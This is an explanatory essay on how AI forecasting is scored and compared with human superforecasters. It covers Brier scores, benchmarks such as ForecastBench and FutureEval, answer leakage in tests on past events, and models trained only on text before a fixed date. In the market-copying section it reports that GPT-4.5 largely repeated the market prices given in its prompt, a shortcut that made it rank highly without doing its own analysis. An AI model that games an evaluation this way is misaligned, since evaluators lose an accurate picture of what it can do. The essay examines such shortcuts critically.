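Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Hazel and Rowan forecast whether each of ten border crises will lead to war, and three of them do. Hazel says 30% every time. Her squared error is 0.49 for each war and 0.09 for each crisis that ends peacefully, so her Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21. Rowan says 80% for four of the crises, including the three that lead to war, and 20% for the other six. His score is (3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.04)/10 = 0.10.

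A forecaster has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. Hazel's is perfect, since she said 30% and 30% of the crises led to war. Rowan's is worse, because none of the six crises he put at 20% led to war. But Rowan can tell the dangerous crises from the others. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) calls this ability resolution and lists it and calibration as the two main components of the Brier score. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

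Hazel's 30% is the *base rate*, the share of similar cases in which the event happens. When events are rare, a forecaster can score well by always predicting the base rate. If only 5% of crises lead to war, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, less than half of Rowan's 0.10, without knowing which crises are dangerous. So a Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

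### Three contests between people and AI

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. The institute's software generates half of them from data series, such as counts of riots or inflation rates, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better). The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4 had scored 0.131. Bastani and his colleagues expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026.

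AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the start-up Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

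The comparison is weakest on the human side. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, so the newer systems answered different questions, and the institute has to estimate how the two groups would compare on the same ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although they do better in teams. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. But aog, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post, thinks the comparison is unfair to AI because it sets a single model against the median of a group. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

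FutureEval, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, avoids the old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, in the same season. The bots don't have access to the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one forecast and those of the professionals into another. In the table, a negative score means that the bots did worse than the professionals.

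| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer, with p = 0.935. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be several points better.

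The scores don't show steady progress either. The bots fell further behind over the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap by spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, and six of the top ten.

The third contest is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and an AI came third. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

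| | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Yes-or-no, half of them generated from data | Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric, written by Metaculus | About fifty on varied events |
| Human side | Median superforecaster forecast from 2024 | Ten professionals in the same season | Anyone who enters |
| AI side | Separate systems | Ten best bots combined | Separate systems |
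| Updating forecasts | No | Not required | Rewarded |

The Cup is the weakest evidence of the three. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that only two of the spring's ten leading people were in the top ten again partway through the summer, and that one AI from the spring's top ten had dropped to 40th. The Cup also gives the most points to forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which favours an entrant that can check the news on every question every day.

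### Geopolitics and long horizons

These headline results don't show how well AI forecasts geopolitics. ForecastBench separates its questions by source, so both groups include geopolitics. The generated questions include one on whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent, and the question about India and Pakistan comes from a forecasting website. Metaculus split its spring results by question format. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but led by 3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to read much into these figures.

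Splitting the questions by topic would have the same problem. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If 15 of those questions had been about geopolitics, and their scores had varied as much as scores did overall, the margin for those 15 would have been about 10 points, so a moderate human lead in geopolitics could easily have gone unnoticed. Combining several seasons would help, although the bots change between them.

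Forecasting results for one topic may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and AI then solved one. These misses could amount to a single piece of bad luck, since they may all have the same cause, and events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Another explanation is that forecasters usually start from the historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when their subject is changing quickly. A war that breaks up an old alliance could cause the same problem in geopolitics.

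Nearly all the evidence also concerns short horizons. FutureEval's spring questions covered events due within about five months, and the Cup runs for about four. ForecastBench includes longer questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but it can't score them yet. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead. Nobody has tested this rigorously, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

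Results from human forecasters suggest that skill still matters for events more than a few weeks away. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems may have a similar advantage, but a four-month contest is too short to show it.

### Copying the market

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and the prices of those bets serve as forecasts. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a ceasefire implies about a 30% chance of one. These prices are usually accurate, so a system that copies them will score well without analysing anything.

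At least one model, GPT-4.5, used market prices this way on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, where models see a recent market price for each question that comes from a market. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly in 26 of 122 cases. This is a shortcut in the sense defined at the start, and it made GPT-4.5 the best model on market questions even after newer models appeared.

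*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by simply repeating the market price given in the prompt. On the benchmark's index, a perfect score is 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly. Superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

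To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error (Brier score) from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 settled market questions from July 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on other questions, was −0.0220.

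Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The adjusted score behind this result uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes the result as losing to the price the entries had been shown, but that price was ten days older and less accurate. Although the older price was easier to beat, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard failed to beat it.

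With 527 tests, a few entries will seem to beat the market by luck, and none of the apparent wins is statistically significant after correcting for this. Cassi's and the superforecasters' results are significant without the correction, which is fair to omit for them because other people had already singled them out. Copying doesn't easily explain Cassi's result, since copying even the newer price would give an adjusted score of zero. The system could still have combined prices from several markets, but its result is much better evidence of independent skill than a high place on the leaderboard.

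Some AI developers have also made money by betting against these markets. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Copying market prices can't produce that profit, but a bettor who is fast enough doesn't need deep insight. According to Astral Codex Ten, a person may take hours to find and analyse one badly priced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds every week. We are also more likely to hear about traders who won than about those who lost.

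### A week's research in half an hour

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said they were close. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

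De Neufville still thinks that AI judgement is generally worse than people's, because people learn from experience how things tend to go. But he now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI can do that analysis. For example, someone who wants to know whether a coalition government will fall might rely on a general sense of how its leaders behave. An AI could look up every similar coalition of the past fifty years and calculate how often they fell.

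There is good evidence that research matters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of the field, reports that the Brier score of AIA Forecaster, a leading system, worsened by a factor of 3.6 in a live test when its developers removed its search tool. In a survey of bot makers, 40% of those with the top 15 bots calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of those in the bottom half. The survey doesn't prove that calculating base rates improved the scores, because better developers may do more of everything.

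A bot's score also depends on its model, and some models evidently make better use of the same news than others. Metaculus runs its own bots with the same basic prompt and, in most cases, the same news service, so differences between them come mostly from the models. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots, while the twelfth-placed bot averaged 5.9. Their margins of error overlap, but Metaculus found over several seasons that the choice of model mattered more than anything else the bots' makers did.

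Good Judgment gives the opposing view, based on a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of American interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong. Before the September 2025 decision to cut rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%.

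That example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the real chance of a cut was 93%, someone who said 100% would still look more accurate than the market 93 times in 100. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and a long record would be much better evidence than one success. Markets also forecast interest-rate decisions unusually well. An AI may add more on questions that have no market, such as an election in a small country, because it can read sources that few people have time for.

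The dispute resembles the one over AlphaStar's clicking. Faster reading makes forecasts better, but it can hide weaker judgement. An experiment could give people and AI systems the same documents, let neither search for more, and allow people enough time to read everything. It would show who draws better conclusions from the same facts, but it wouldn't test the skill of deciding what to look for, which is part of an analyst's job.

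People are becoming faster too. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Professional forecasters also use language models now, so the human forecasts in these contests are partly the work of AI.

### How tests on past events leak the answers

Asking about past events would let testers pose thousands of questions, score the answers immediately, and retest the same system after each improvement. But it is hard to make sure that the system has no access to the outcomes.

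Outcomes leak most directly through the model's training data. Telling the model to ignore them doesn't work. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to respond as if an outcome were unknown.

Searching the web creates another leak. A tester can ask a search engine for articles published before a certain date, but the engine may have the date wrong, or the publisher may have updated the article later. In a test on past questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and superforecasters 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. If each forecast used 60 results and the leaks were spread at random, about 63% of forecasts would include at least one. Many leaks probably give away little, but a few useful ones could account for a lead as small as 0.003.

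The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects only old questions whose answers are already known, and one asks whether a certain president will leave office before 2035. The answer must be yes, because the question would still be open if the president were in office. A system could learn this pattern without knowing anything about the country.

Claims that AI has beaten human forecasters can be fragile. In one case, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions and a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.0952, where lower is better. But the system had scored 0.0999 before its developers corrected its calibration, and they didn't correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way. Danny Halawi, another researcher, found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

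Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents all these leaks, as Metaculus (2026) argues for FutureEval. But by the time testers have enough results, developers may have replaced the model.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Before the outcomes are known, testers can ask a model related questions and check whether its forecasts are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does this with rules that any set of probabilities must follow. The simplest is that the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 1.

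Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that Arland will withdraw its troops by June and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. If the system had to trade at those odds, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome, one for $0.60 and the other for $0.55, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.15, pay out $1 and keep $0.15 whatever Arland does. Economists call a sure profit like this arbitrage, and one of the study's measures of inconsistency is named after it.

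Other rules connect different events. The chance of war by June can't be higher than the chance of war by December, and the chance that Arland invades and Corland sends troops can't be higher than the chance that Arland invades. These checks are especially useful for long-range forecasts, since a tester can apply them today to ones about 2040.

However, passing these checks proves little. A forecaster who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite passes the first one. Failing is more informative because it shows at least one of the forecasts is wrong. De Neufville says AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but still sometimes misapply probability.

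### Conditional forecasts

Governments usually want to know what will happen if they do something. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of war if Corland sends troops. Conditional forecasts are closer to the what-if check than ordinary forecasts are, and AI systems seem to be worse at them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they were waiting for a new experiment to measure the gap.

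Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If Corland doesn't send troops, the tester has to discard the forecast.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can give bad advice. Suppose that 200 past crises, half of them tense and half calm, turned out as follows:

| Crisis | Wars when the ally sent troops | Wars when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Calm | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
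| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Forecasters who know only whether an ally has sent troops should put the chance of war at 25% if it has and 16% if it hasn't. Within each kind of crisis, though, war was less common when the ally sent troops. The overall rate is higher with troops because allies mostly sent them when war was already likely. If nothing else differed between the crises, Corland would be safer sending troops. A forecaster could get both percentages exactly right without knowing this.

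An AI can partly deal with this by making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast, but a machine can handle them. At least one company already tries something similar, although no study shows how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that matters.

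To measure causal forecasts directly, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to find the real chance of each outcome with and without the change. Real crises can't provide these answers, but the game's rules are invented, as in crisis simulations. The hope expressed in Astral Codex Ten is that the difference between a system's ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and in the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet.

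### Models that stop at a date

Another way to test forecasts of past events is to train a model only on text written before they happened. Hassabis's relativity test needs a model like this, and researchers have built several families of them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, which consists of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Ranke-4B has earlier cutoffs, between 1913 and 1946.

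If a model's training data stopped in 1913, a tester could ask it about the next thirty years and score the answers the same day, while a live tournament would have to wait thirty years. The tester could also change one fact in the prompt, for example by adding that Britain has promised to stay out of any war on the continent, and see whether the model's forecast of a general war changes. The historical record can't be used to score the altered forecast, but if the model's forecasts never changed in response to such facts, that would suggest it was relying on a base rate.

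As with the relativity test, old text is scarce, so these models are small and a bad forecast may only reflect their size. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. Good forecasts from such a model can't have come from leaked answers.

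Luo and colleagues filtered their text by date to keep out newer facts. They also built a set of 2,344 historical events to test the model's knowledge and check whether it stops at the cutoff date.

Even a perfect cutoff wouldn't remove the tester's hindsight. Someone writing questions for a model whose training data ends in 1913 knows about Sarajevo, and is far more likely to ask whether the murder of an archduke could start a European war than to ask about the many incidents that didn't lead to war. A model could do well on such questions by noticing that the tester always seems to expect disaster. Taking questions from newspapers of the time would help, because their writers didn't know which crises would matter.
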